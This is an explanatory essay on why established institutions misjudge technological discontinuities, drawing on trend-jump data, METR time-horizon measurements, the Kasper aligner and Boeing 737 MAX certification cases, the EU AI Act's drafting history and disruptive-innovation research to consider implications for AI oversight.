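# Why established institutions misjudge AI discontinuities, and what that means for oversight

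## What counts as a discontinuity, and what counts as misjudging one

A technological discontinuity is a sharp break in a technology's development. Management scholars have studied these breaks since the 1980s, largely because organisations that led a field before a break often fared badly after it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in the subject. The companies that train the most capable AI models are known as frontier developers. They and the public bodies that oversee them designed many of their tests and rules for much weaker systems than the ones they now have to judge.

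An established institution is an organisation whose routines, staff and duties took shape before the change it faces. Leading firms, regulators and ministries all qualify. A body only three years old can also qualify. For example, a safety team that designed its tests in 2023 is established relative to a model released in 2026.

Do such institutions misjudge discontinuities? The answer depends on the meaning of the word, and writers use it for two quite different things.

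### Jumps off a trend

In the statistical sense, a discontinuity is progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted. AI Impacts uses this definition in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), which it began in order to learn whether AI might advance abruptly. The researchers measure a discontinuity's size in years. They calculate how long it would have taken to get from the last data point to the new one at the past rate of progress, then subtract the years that actually passed.

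Suppose a quantity has risen by 2 units a year and then rises by 20 units in a single year. That is ten years of progress at the old rate in one year, so the new value is nine years ahead of trend. AI Impacts would not count this as a discontinuity, because its threshold is ten years for a "moderate" discontinuity and a hundred for a "large" one. The group also judges by eye whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall outside any plausible continuation, and calls the cases that pass "robust".

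Across 38 historical trends, from bridge spans to explosives, the group found 63 events that produced a total of 88 jumps of ten years or more. Only ten of those events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons are the starkest example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had around 4,500 times the power of TNT.

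These counts are weak evidence about technology in general. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the 32% in which it found a large, robust jump is at best an upper bound. Even in that sample, such jumps made up only about 14% of total progress in the average trend.

The size of a jump also depends on what people choose to measure. For a short message, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, represented about two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The shape of the expected trend matters just as much. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was around 400 years early if ship sizes were expected to grow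 exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early on the steeper curve that warship sizes had been following.

Smooth progress can produce a sudden jump. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when two British airmen flew it non-stop about four times as fast as the best liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane, given the range, would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. The break in crossing times was sudden, but anyone following the range of aircraft had years of notice.

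### Changes that make knowledge obsolete

The other meaning concerns what people in an organisation know how to do. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson set it out in 1986 in *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments*, a study of the cement, airline and minicomputer industries. In their terms, some breakthroughs enhance competence, which means they greatly improve a product while building on skills that existing firms have. Others destroy competence, because the new technology requires skills that the leading firms lack and makes their old ones much less valuable.

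A change can be very large in this sense but modest in the statistical one. AlexNet, a neural network, won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. AI Impacts found that its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the contest's earlier trend, though that trend covered only two years, so the calculation is weak evidence. Yet specialists in computer vision had spent much of their careers designing by hand the visual features that a program should look for, and within a few years networks that learned their own features had displaced most of that work. The *Great Eastern* is closer to the reverse case. It was far larger than the trend in ship sizes predicted, but it was still recognisably a steamship.

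An institution can cope with a jump by revising its numbers if its knowledge still applies. If not, it needs different people asking different questions, and it may not notice this need because the figures it has always collected can still look normal.

### Fast growth with no break at all

Growth can also overwhelm an institution while staying on trend, as the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, shows. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the measure in March 2025.

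In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, then timed skilled people on them and tested 13 AI models. The easiest tasks took a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A hard one, speeding up a program for testing financial trades by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip, took eight hours. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time people needed, then found the task length at which that chance was 50%. This length, called the model's time horizon, was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models then available. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

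People easily misread the time horizon. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The horizon covers only self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, not everything a person could do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people used as the benchmark to new hires or freelancers, who would be slower than someone who already knows the project. Succeeding "half the time" is also an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

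*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months and public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The 50-minute and 27-hour figures come from different tests. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, and the November update added much longer and more open-ended work, as *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported. Their ratio is therefore not a measured growth factor, though it implies a doubling about every four months, close to the reported 3.6.

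The growth rate of AI time horizons looks more reliable than the horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human working times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, that makes continued doubling at the longer lengths more impressive.

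A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older seven-month pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post responding to the January revision, had already estimated growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no slowdown so far.

Suppose a panel reviews its AI rules every January. One year the best model has a horizon of one hour, and the next year ten hours. If the panel's members expect the same gain again, they will plan for 19 hours, but the true figure will be about 100. By AI Impacts' method, the gain of 90 hours is ten years of progress at nine hours a year. Because it arrived in one year, it is nine years ahead of trend, just like the 20-unit jump described earlier. If the panel had used an exponential trend, the same gain would have counted as no discontinuity,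 so the surprise came entirely from its choice of a linear one.

Drawing the right kind of curve helps, but even a specialist who knows the trend well can quickly lose confidence in a forecast. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who now works at METR, predicted in mid-January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best measured figure was then about five hours. Within weeks METR put a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and by early March, seven weeks after the prediction, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative. The forecast may have been better than she thought. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and November's figure of 27 hours, though measured on different tasks, is close to her original guess.

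A trend that experts can extrapolate may still be too fast for institutions to manage. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) offers five tests of whether AI continues the pattern of earlier technologies or breaks with it. One is whether simple models still predict its performance. Another is whether labour markets, education and law can adapt within years, or whether change overwhelms them within months. Tenfold annual growth could fit a simple model and still be too fast for these institutions to adapt to.

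### From a signal to a decision

Five steps separate a technical change from an institution's response. A signal appears, such as a test result or an odd incident. Somebody categorises it. Somebody projects it forward. The institution weighs that projection against its interests, which include money, reputation and legal duties. Then it acts, or it does not. In real organisations these steps affect one another, since interests influence the choice of category, and the categories in use determine which signals anyone collects. It is still useful to distinguish the steps, because a mistake at one needs a different remedy from a mistake at another.

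A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so the farther it has to go, the more speed it needs. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. In the early 1950s, rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes. Grace argues that someone watching both trends could have predicted that weapons would suddenly cross oceans far faster once rockets had the range, which happened in 1957.

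Officials underestimate the rocket if they recognize it as a future intercontinental weapon but don't expect it until 1990, or if they get the date right but expect far too little destructive power. They misclassify it if they treat it as artillery and send the reports to gunnery experts, so that the wrong rules, tests and staff apply. Better forecasts of artillery ranges would not correct this error. Misclassification is especially easy with architectural innovation, a change in how known components work together, because each component still looks familiar.

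The officials may also get the category and the date right, and the ministry may still fail to act. Outsiders notice this failure first, but on its own it is poor evidence of misjudgement. The ministry may lack the money or legal power to act, expect much better information next year, or even benefit from the delay.

The Atlantic telegraph shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether people who failed to act had misjudged a technology. The 1858 cable worked for about a month, and the next working one took another eight years, a delay Grace attributes mostly to lack of support. Perhaps the people who withheld their money underestimated the telegraph. But they had seen several attempts fail and one cable stop working, so even an investor who knew exactly what a working cable would be worth could have declined to invest. With the *Great Eastern*, inaction would have been the better policy.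 A harbour board that refused to rebuild its docks for ships of that size would have looked slow to adapt at the launch, but its decision would have looked sensible for decades, because the ship lost money for years and nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

To show that an institution misjudged a discontinuity, one needs to know what people inside it believed at the time and what they could have known. The evidence can come from written forecasts, budgets, minutes and records of which department handled the issue. A forecast far below what the available evidence supported suggests underestimating. Assigning the issue to the wrong department, or handling it under the wrong statute, suggests misclassifying. If an internal memo was accurate but no one acted on it, the institution may be at fault for its inaction but not for its judgement.

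### Who oversees AI at the end of 2026

Safety teams inside frontier AI developers usually see a signal first. They test models before release and compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which the developer or the law requires stronger safeguards. Outside evaluators run their own tests and review the companies' evidence. One such evaluator, METR, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and depends on the companies for access to models. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, supply technical expertise to the state but generally lack regulators' power to compel companies to act. One such regulator, the European AI Office, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act.

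The four layers overlap a good deal, so they provide fewer than four independent chances to catch a mistake. METR is a partner of the AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so a flaw in its tests could mislead people in several places at once. Outsiders also depend on developers' consent for much of what they know. In October 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Newsroom America reported that the answer was perhaps a factor of two. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published account. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative for their conclusions about risk, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish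 its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Officials who rely on the public version have to categorise and project a signal without seeing most of the evidence for it.

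## How institutions fit a new technology into old categories

Officials can have all the evidence in front of them and still put a technology in the wrong category. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990), the best-known account of how this happens, comes from business research and seeks to explain why leading firms sometimes fail at changes that look minor. Xerox, for example, invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier. In the mid-1970s competitors began selling smaller, more reliable copiers that required little new science. Xerox took almost eight years to bring out a competitive machine and lost half its market share in the meantime. RCA's engineers built a portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed inferior. Sony used such radios to enter the American market, and for years it made them with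 technology licensed from RCA.

Both companies had plenty of technical skill. On this account, they struggled because they understood the parts of the new product much better than how those parts worked together.

### Familiar parts, new connections

A product's components are its physically distinct parts, each of which does a defined job. Its architecture is the way those parts fit and work together. A maker of ceiling fans needs to know about motors and blades, which is component knowledge. It also needs to know what size of blade a given motor can turn, which is architectural knowledge. An innovation can make either kind of knowledge obsolete, or both, or neither, which gives four types:

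| | The parts work on the same principles | The parts work on new principles |
|---|---|---|
| **The connections between parts stay the same** | Incremental: a ceiling fan with a better blade or a stronger motor | Modular: a telephone with a digital dialling device in place of an analogue one |
| **The connections between parts change** | Architectural: a portable fan in place of a ceiling fan | Radical: central air conditioning in place of a fan |

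Henderson and Clark treat these as differences of degree. A portable fan has much the same parts as a ceiling fan, but it is smaller and stands in the room, so its weight, motor size and airflow constrain one another in new ways. A company that has made ceiling fans for decades will see at once that central air conditioning is a different business, but it may well think it already knows how to make a portable fan.

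The company's confidence comes from how its industry developed. In a young industry, nobody knows how the product should fit together. Early carmakers tried petrol, electric and steam power, and some cars had tillers instead of steering wheels. Eventually the industry settles on one arrangement, called a dominant design, and engineers stop revisiting the basic choices. Once petrol cars became standard, designers no longer considered steam for new models. Firms now competed by improving the parts, so they concentrated on studying parts.

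Engineers' knowledge of how a product's parts connect becomes part of the way they work. A fan company sets up a motor group and a blade group, and has them meet every week because motors and blades affect each other. Those meetings are a communication channel. The controller's designers learn that they need to know the motor's torque but almost nothing about its materials, so they stop paying attention to materials. That is an information filter, a habit or procedure an organisation uses to decide which signals deserve attention. When a customer wants a quieter fan, the engineers first check the fit between the motor and its housing, because that has worked before.

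These habits save a great deal of time. They also mean that after some years nobody has to think about why the parts fit together as they do, and perhaps nobody knows. One carmaker discovered this in the 1970s, when its engineers used their usual methods to design a bonnet in a new steel that allowed thinner, lighter panels. In tests, the bonnet shook with the engine's vibrations. The engineers then found that their methods worked well for ordinary steel, but no one quite knew why.

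When the connections between components change, the old habits continue. The motor and blade groups still meet every week, though they may be discussing the wrong things. Information about the new interactions goes to people who have learned to ignore it, or reaches nobody because no regular meeting covers it. Even a firm that recognises the change has to work out which of its habits still apply, while a newcomer can build its organisation around the new design from the start. Established aircraft makers knew they would have to learn about jet engines, but they failed to see how the engines would interact differently with the rest of the aircraft. Henderson and Clark count this failure among the reasons Boeing rose to lead the industry.

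### Kasper and the "copy"

Their main evidence comes from a less familiar product, the photolithographic aligner. To make a chip, a manufacturer coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines light onto it through a mask, which works like a stencil. The aligner positions the mask over the wafer and exposes the coating. In the first commercial machines, the mask touched the wafer, which could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. Proximity aligners avoided this by holding the mask a small distance away.

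By 1973 Kasper Instruments, then five years old, supplied about half the market for contact aligners. In those five years its skilled designers had cut the smallest feature its machines could print from fifteen microns to five. In 1973 Kasper also became the first company to sell a contact aligner that could work in proximity mode. Nearly half the machines it sold from 1974 onward had this mode, but customers rarely used it.

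The reason was the mechanism that sets the gap between mask and wafer. In a contact aligner, it separates the two only while the machine lines them up. They touch during the exposure, so small errors in the gap hardly matter. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask at a precise height and exactly parallel to the wafer during the exposure. Its accuracy depends as much on how it fits into the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper thought of the new machine as a modified contact aligner, so it altered the old mechanism slightly and put the product on sale.

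Customers soon complained about accuracy. Either the gap mechanism or distortion of the wafer during processing can put the mask and wafer out of line. Processing had been the main cause with contact aligners, so Kasper blamed it again and spent very little time improving the mechanism. Kasper was following a rule of thumb with a good record, though the decision looks careless in hindsight.

Then Canon brought out a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism. A team at Kasper evaluated it by the criteria the firm used for its own machines, criteria it had developed for contact aligners. By those criteria Canon's machine looked like Kasper's, and the team pronounced it "merely a copy". Canon's machine was better, but the team overlooked its main advance because they did not consider the gap mechanism important. Kasper's sales declined until it left the industry in 1981. By 1986 Canon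 accounted for 67% of cumulative proximity aligner sales by value, and Kasper for 8%.

Perkin-Elmer, which led the next generation of the technology, made a subtler mistake, which suggests that an institution can forecast each trend correctly and still misjudge the result. Its machines scanned an image of the mask across the wafer, while a rival technology, the stepper, projected the image onto one part of the wafer at a time. When Perkin-Elmer's engineers compared the two, they accurately forecast the progress of the individual components but did not see how better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings would combine to give the stepper a decisive advantage.

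GCA, which took the lead with the first steppers, called Nikon's improved version a copy too. Unlike Kasper, it came to recognise the threat fully, but this was not enough because it had organised its engineers by component. Few of them were responsible for how the optics worked with the rest of the machine, which was where Nikon had made its improvements.

Over two years, Henderson and Clark collected research costs and sales for every product development project in the industry from 1962, when work on the first commercial aligner began, to 1986. They interviewed more than a hundred people, including each project's senior design engineer where possible, and had the interviewees correct the resulting histories. The industry leader lost its place in each of the four waves of architectural innovation they counted, even though in nearly every case it had invested heavily in the new generation.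 This is hard to reconcile with disruption theory, which explains such failures by the leader's lack of interest in the new product.

The study covers only one industry, which the researchers chose partly because it offered several examples of the effect. Most of the interviews took place years after the events, when everybody knew which firms had won. Kasper also struggled to design an accurate automatic alignment system and to run a high-volume factory, and its top management changed several times in the late 1970s. A history like this can't establish how the company would have done with a better gap mechanism. The researchers also couldn't compare architectural with radical change in the same industry, because aligners that used X-rays or electron beams had not yet come into wide use. The aligner data therefore don't test their claim that firms find radical change easier to recognise,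 which is plausible but rests mostly on reasoning.

### How regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator divides its work among specialists and has rules about what they can safely ignore. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on both when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017.

The Boeing 737 MAX was a more fuel-efficient version of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing was under pressure from a new Airbus and believed it had no time to design an aircraft from scratch. The MAX's larger engines did not fit under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up, which made the nose tend to rise in certain manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics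 Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensors on two aircraft indicated that the nose was much too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed it down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA handled the Boeing 737 MAX under its Changed Product Rule. Under this rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft has to show that the parts it changes, and any parts the changes affect, comply with the regulations, but it does not have to reassess the rest. The rule is an information filter in Henderson and Clark's sense, and usually a helpful one, because it spares engineers from rechecking equipment that has flown safely for years.

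The faulty sensors measured the angle at which air meets the wing. Boeing had not changed that sensing system from the previous 737, and no other change affected it. MCAS relied on it, but the rule did not require anyone to examine unchanged systems that a new one relied on. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities identified this gap after the crashes, in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They concluded that the certification process handled separate changes well, but not how changes accumulate and interact.

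According to these reviewers, the people who wrote the rule meant assessors to assume that a change affected the whole aircraft unless someone showed otherwise. In practice, Boeing presented each change separately, with its own proof of compliance. The FAA's guidance on which changes were large enough to need a new certificate dealt mainly with big structural alterations and did not count changes in software or crew tasks. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a version of the existing 737.

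Old assumptions about pilots carried over in the same way. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to a malfunction within about four seconds, one to recognise it and three to react. The reviewers traced the three seconds back to an era when crews constantly watched the autopilot, and found no studies to support the FAA's guidance. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee's staff found that Boeing never told the FAA about this.

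Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. After flight tests revealed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover that too and greatly increased its power to push the nose down. Boeing did not submit certification documents on the increase, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Some people at the FAA knew about it anyway, because the agency's test pilots had flown the aircraft. But the FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment did not know about the increase when he recommended handing oversight of MCAS to Boeing, and neither did the official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual, according to an inspector general's timeline described in The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

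The FAA, like most aviation authorities, delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. In late 2013 it had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all 91. The Boeing organisation that did this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45, including 24 engineers. The joint reviewers did not consider heavy delegation unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stayed closely involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing was checking it properly.

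Boeing's paperwork made this worse. The company had written many of its submissions as revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them and went to separate groups at the FAA. According to HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system*, a Boeing presentation stated that the company had not evaluated MCAS as a separate "new/novel" system. That label would have required the FAA to be closely involved in testing it. The joint reviewers thought MCAS should have been classed as novel, partly because it used the stabiliser to change how the control column felt to the pilot, which the regulations had not anticipated. They believed a formal FAA analysis would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The reviewers made this judgement after two crashes,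 but they could identify the specific analysis that the FAA had skipped.

Unlike Kasper, which fooled itself, some people at Boeing had a commercial reason to prefer the old category. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan. Boeing replied to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its staff had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and had called it new. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the account of these events, accepted that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system.

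So the old label was misleading without being false, and a busy official would have found it hard to challenge. An agency that examines modified products lightly also gives every applicant a reason to present a new product as a modified one. More candour from Boeing would have helped, but auditors also found a weakness in the FAA's methods. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that both organisations had followed the established process, and that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models. The auditors' web page still lists an update of the Changed Product Rule as an open recommendation.

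### What the drafts of the AI Act reveal

Successive drafts of the European Union's AI Act allow a test of the same idea on AI, because they record how officials classified the technology and when. The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and imposed few or no duties on most others. This scheme suits a program built to sort CVs, but it is harder to apply to a model that can also translate contracts and write software, because the developer may have no particular use in mind.

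EU lawmakers were drafting rules for general-purpose AI a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, contrary to the common story that they had not thought about such models until then. Member states negotiate EU laws in the Council, where a different country takes the presidency every six months. Eighteen of them sent in written comments on the proposal during 2021, as Council of the EU (2021) recorded, and the Slovenian presidency used these to draft a first, partial compromise, which it shared on 29 November 2021. The draft included a new article specifically on general-purpose AI, meaning systems for widely applicable functions such as translation, speech recognition and question answering.

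The Slovenian presidency of the EU Council proposed an article excluding general-purpose AI systems from the Artificial Intelligence Act. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the reasoning, which was that a general-purpose system has no "intended purpose" in the sense of the law, so putting one on the market should not, by itself, trigger any of the law's requirements. The exclusion ended only if someone combined the system with a high-risk application. *EU Council Publishes Changes to Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*, from the law firm Sidley, noted that the Act's overall structure had not changed.

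The drafters had noticed general-purpose AI and described it reasonably well. The text doesn't show whether they underestimated how capable such systems would become. Their law sorted systems by purpose, and they concluded that a system without a purpose fell outside it. Kasper's evaluators reasoned in much the same way when they judged Canon's machine by criteria that left out its most important feature.

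There was a decent argument for the exclusion. A translation model may do little harm until someone applies it to a particular task, and a hospital that builds it into its emergency department knows far more about that use than the developer does. In effect, the drafters treated general-purpose AI as a component and made whoever assembled the final product responsible for it. This approach was natural when AI reached the public mainly inside other companies' products, but less so once hundreds of millions of people were using the general-purpose system directly.

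The exclusion was the presidency's position for less than six months. On 13 May 2022 the French presidency proposed to delete it and apply some of the Act's obligations to general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" (Open Future, *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope*, 2022). Under the draft, developers of these systems would also have to cooperate with the companies that built on them, so that those companies could comply (Council of the EU, 2022). Member states discussed the plan four days later (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, 2022). In August the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, published *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which argued that the Act had to be ready for very rapid progress.

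The French text covered general-purpose systems more than three months before ChatGPT's release, so its drafters were not taken completely by surprise. But it kept the old way of thinking about risk, in which a general-purpose system mattered because somebody might put it to a use on the high-risk list. It had no separate category for dangers that come from a model's own abilities, whichever product the model ends up in.

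That category emerged in 2023, during the final negotiations between the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission. According to a note from the Council of the EU, negotiators had outlined possible compromises on general-purpose AI before the fourth round of talks but had no concrete text. By December they were working from the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), which contained obligations for the models themselves as well as for systems built with them. The presidency explained in Council of the EU (2023) that national authorities could oversee AI systems, but that models would need more centralised oversight, for which the EU would create an AI Office.

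ChatGPT probably contributed to this change. Before its release, governments had stretched the existing categories, and a year later they were adding a new one with its own supervisor. But the drafts don't show how much ChatGPT mattered. A compromise text records what governments would accept, which may differ from what any of their officials believed, and lobbying may also have influenced it.

The Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. It now contains both schemes. Rules based on use still cover AI systems, and separate rules cover general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation. The EU has since been negotiating amendments, which the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) presents as a simplification of how the Act takes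 effect. In April 2026 the Council's presidency was still asking member states for flexibility on five topics (Council of the EU, 2026). One was how the AI Office and national authorities should divide responsibility for an AI system when the same company develops both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, as with ChatGPT. Governments were still negotiating over who supervises such systems more than four years after the Council first drafted an article on general-purpose AI.

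### Better versions of old things

People are most likely to misclassify a new system when it looks like a better version of something they know, because they already have a category for it and the system does well on that category's tests. Canon's aligner resembled Kasper's, MCAS resembled an existing trim system, and general-purpose AI could easily pass for an improved translator or speech recogniser. In each case the resemblance is real, which makes the old category easy to defend.

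Routine upgrades to AI systems therefore deserve particular suspicion. Suppose a developer takes an already assessed chat model and adds long-term memory, access to other software and permission to work unattended for a day. Each addition may be familiar, and a team that reviews them one at a time may find little to worry about, but the parts now work together differently. An evaluator who reused the chat model's assessment would repeat Kasper's mistake, because an error that once produced a bad answer can now stay in memory and guide hundreds of actions before anyone checks.

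However, treating every upgrade as a new technology would be a poor response. In 2019 the joint reviewers noted that only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years, so airlines had an excellent safety record while the FAA's filters were in place. The aligner makers and the 737 MAX are famous because something went wrong, so they don't show how often an old category works well.

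An easier precaution is for an assessor who has asked what an upgrade changes, and what those changes affect, to also ask which unchanged parts the upgrade now depends on. The 737 MAX, for example, had two sensors measuring the angle of the oncoming air, but its MCAS flight-control software used only one at a time.

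## Why institutions that see a change may still gain by not acting

Kasper lost its market because it did not recognise what Canon had built. Other companies recognise a new technology, and sometimes invent it, yet leave others to sell it. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave the best-known explanation in his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. He argued that good management causes market leaders to neglect some important technologies.

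### How good management leads to neglect

Christensen developed his theory by studying the makers of hard disk drives. Around 1980 the leading firms sold eight-inch drives to minicomputer makers, who wanted more storage every year. The first 5.25-inch drives held 10 megabytes at most, but minicomputer makers wanted at least 40. If a manager had asked these customers about the smaller drive, they would have truthfully said they had no use for it. Firms also expected it to earn thin profits in a small market, so they tended to favor other projects when dividing up their research budgets.

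New firms sold the small drives to makers of desktop computers, who cared more about size and price than about storage. Within a few years the drives could store enough data for minicomputers too, and the old leaders, which had turned the product down, were behind in it.

This can happen without anyone at the leading firm making an obvious mistake. The firm puts its money and engineers into the improvements its best customers ask for, which Christensen called sustaining innovation. He and his co-author Michael Raynor also argued that leaders usually end up offering more than most customers can use. This "overshoot" leaves room for a disruptive innovation, a product that is worse by the usual measures but simpler and cheaper. Leaders often have the skills to make such a product themselves, which is why Christensen recommended giving it to a separate unit. The theory became very popular, and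 in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) complained that it was widely misunderstood.

Managers can neglect a technology in this way without underestimating it. A manager may expect the small drive to improve but still prefer this year's profits, and a better forecast would not change that decision.

### What disk-drive makers had to lose

Economists' simpler explanation for the leaders' reluctance is that the leaders already make money from the product the new one would replace. Suppose a new drive would earn 10. An established firm that sold it would lose 6 in profits on old drives, so it would gain only 4, while a newcomer would gain the full 10. If the drive costs 5 to develop, the newcomer will go ahead and the established firm will wait. Economists call this effect cannibalisation. The opposite effect, pre-emption, arises when an established firm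 expects a newcomer to launch anyway. It will then lose those old sales whatever it does, so it may as well launch first.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured how strongly the two forces acted on disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998, and any difference in innovation costs between old and new firms. According to Igami's 2013 draft, only about half of the established firms across five generations of drives ever adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

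Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would substitute new drives for old ones, then calculated what each firm would earn with any given number of rivals. Igami next inferred the cost of innovating from what firms did. If a firm stayed out when it could have earned a lot from the new drive, the cost must have been high. Finally, Igami simulated the industry again with firms ignoring one motive at a time.

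Igami found that established firms had a substantial cost advantage over newcomers and strong reasons to pre-empt them, but still held back. Cannibalisation could explain at least 57% of the gap in innovation. Igami suggested that much of what researchers had taken for organisational inertia may be firms' reluctance to compete with themselves.

The model assumes that firms look ahead and calculate correctly, so it cannot detect misjudgement directly. If managers delayed because they thought small drives had no future, their delay would appear in the estimates as a high cost of innovating. Still, the result means that self-interest alone could account for more than half of a famous case of corporate blindness. The delay was not necessarily bad for others, either. In the draft's simulations, broad patents sometimes left society better off despite slowing innovation, because fewer firms spent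 money duplicating one another's work.

### Putting 77 cases to the experts

Disk drives are an unusual industry, as Christensen admitted. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh examined how well the theory fits elsewhere. They took 77 examples from Christensen's books and surveyed or interviewed one or more experts on each to find out whether the case showed four elements of the theory. The interviewers did not mention disruption until the end.

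| Element | Cases that showed it | A case that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders were steadily improving their product | 53 of 77 | Local butchers, whose tools had not changed for decades when large meatpackers replaced them |
| The product came to exceed customers' needs | 17 of 77 | Surgery, where one expert wondered if overshoot would mean "too little risk of death" |
| Leaders could have responded but failed to | 47 of 77 | US law schools, whose accrediting body limits online teaching |
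| Leaders floundered as a result | 48 of 77 | Department stores, which carried on alongside catalogue sales |

Only seven cases showed all four elements, and in 29 the leaders did not flounder. The count of seven is a little unfair to Christensen, because overshoot was so rare that no more than 17 cases could have shown all four. But the elements are supposed to form a chain, with each helping to cause the next. If they were unrelated, chance alone would have produced four or five such cases, not many fewer than the seven found.

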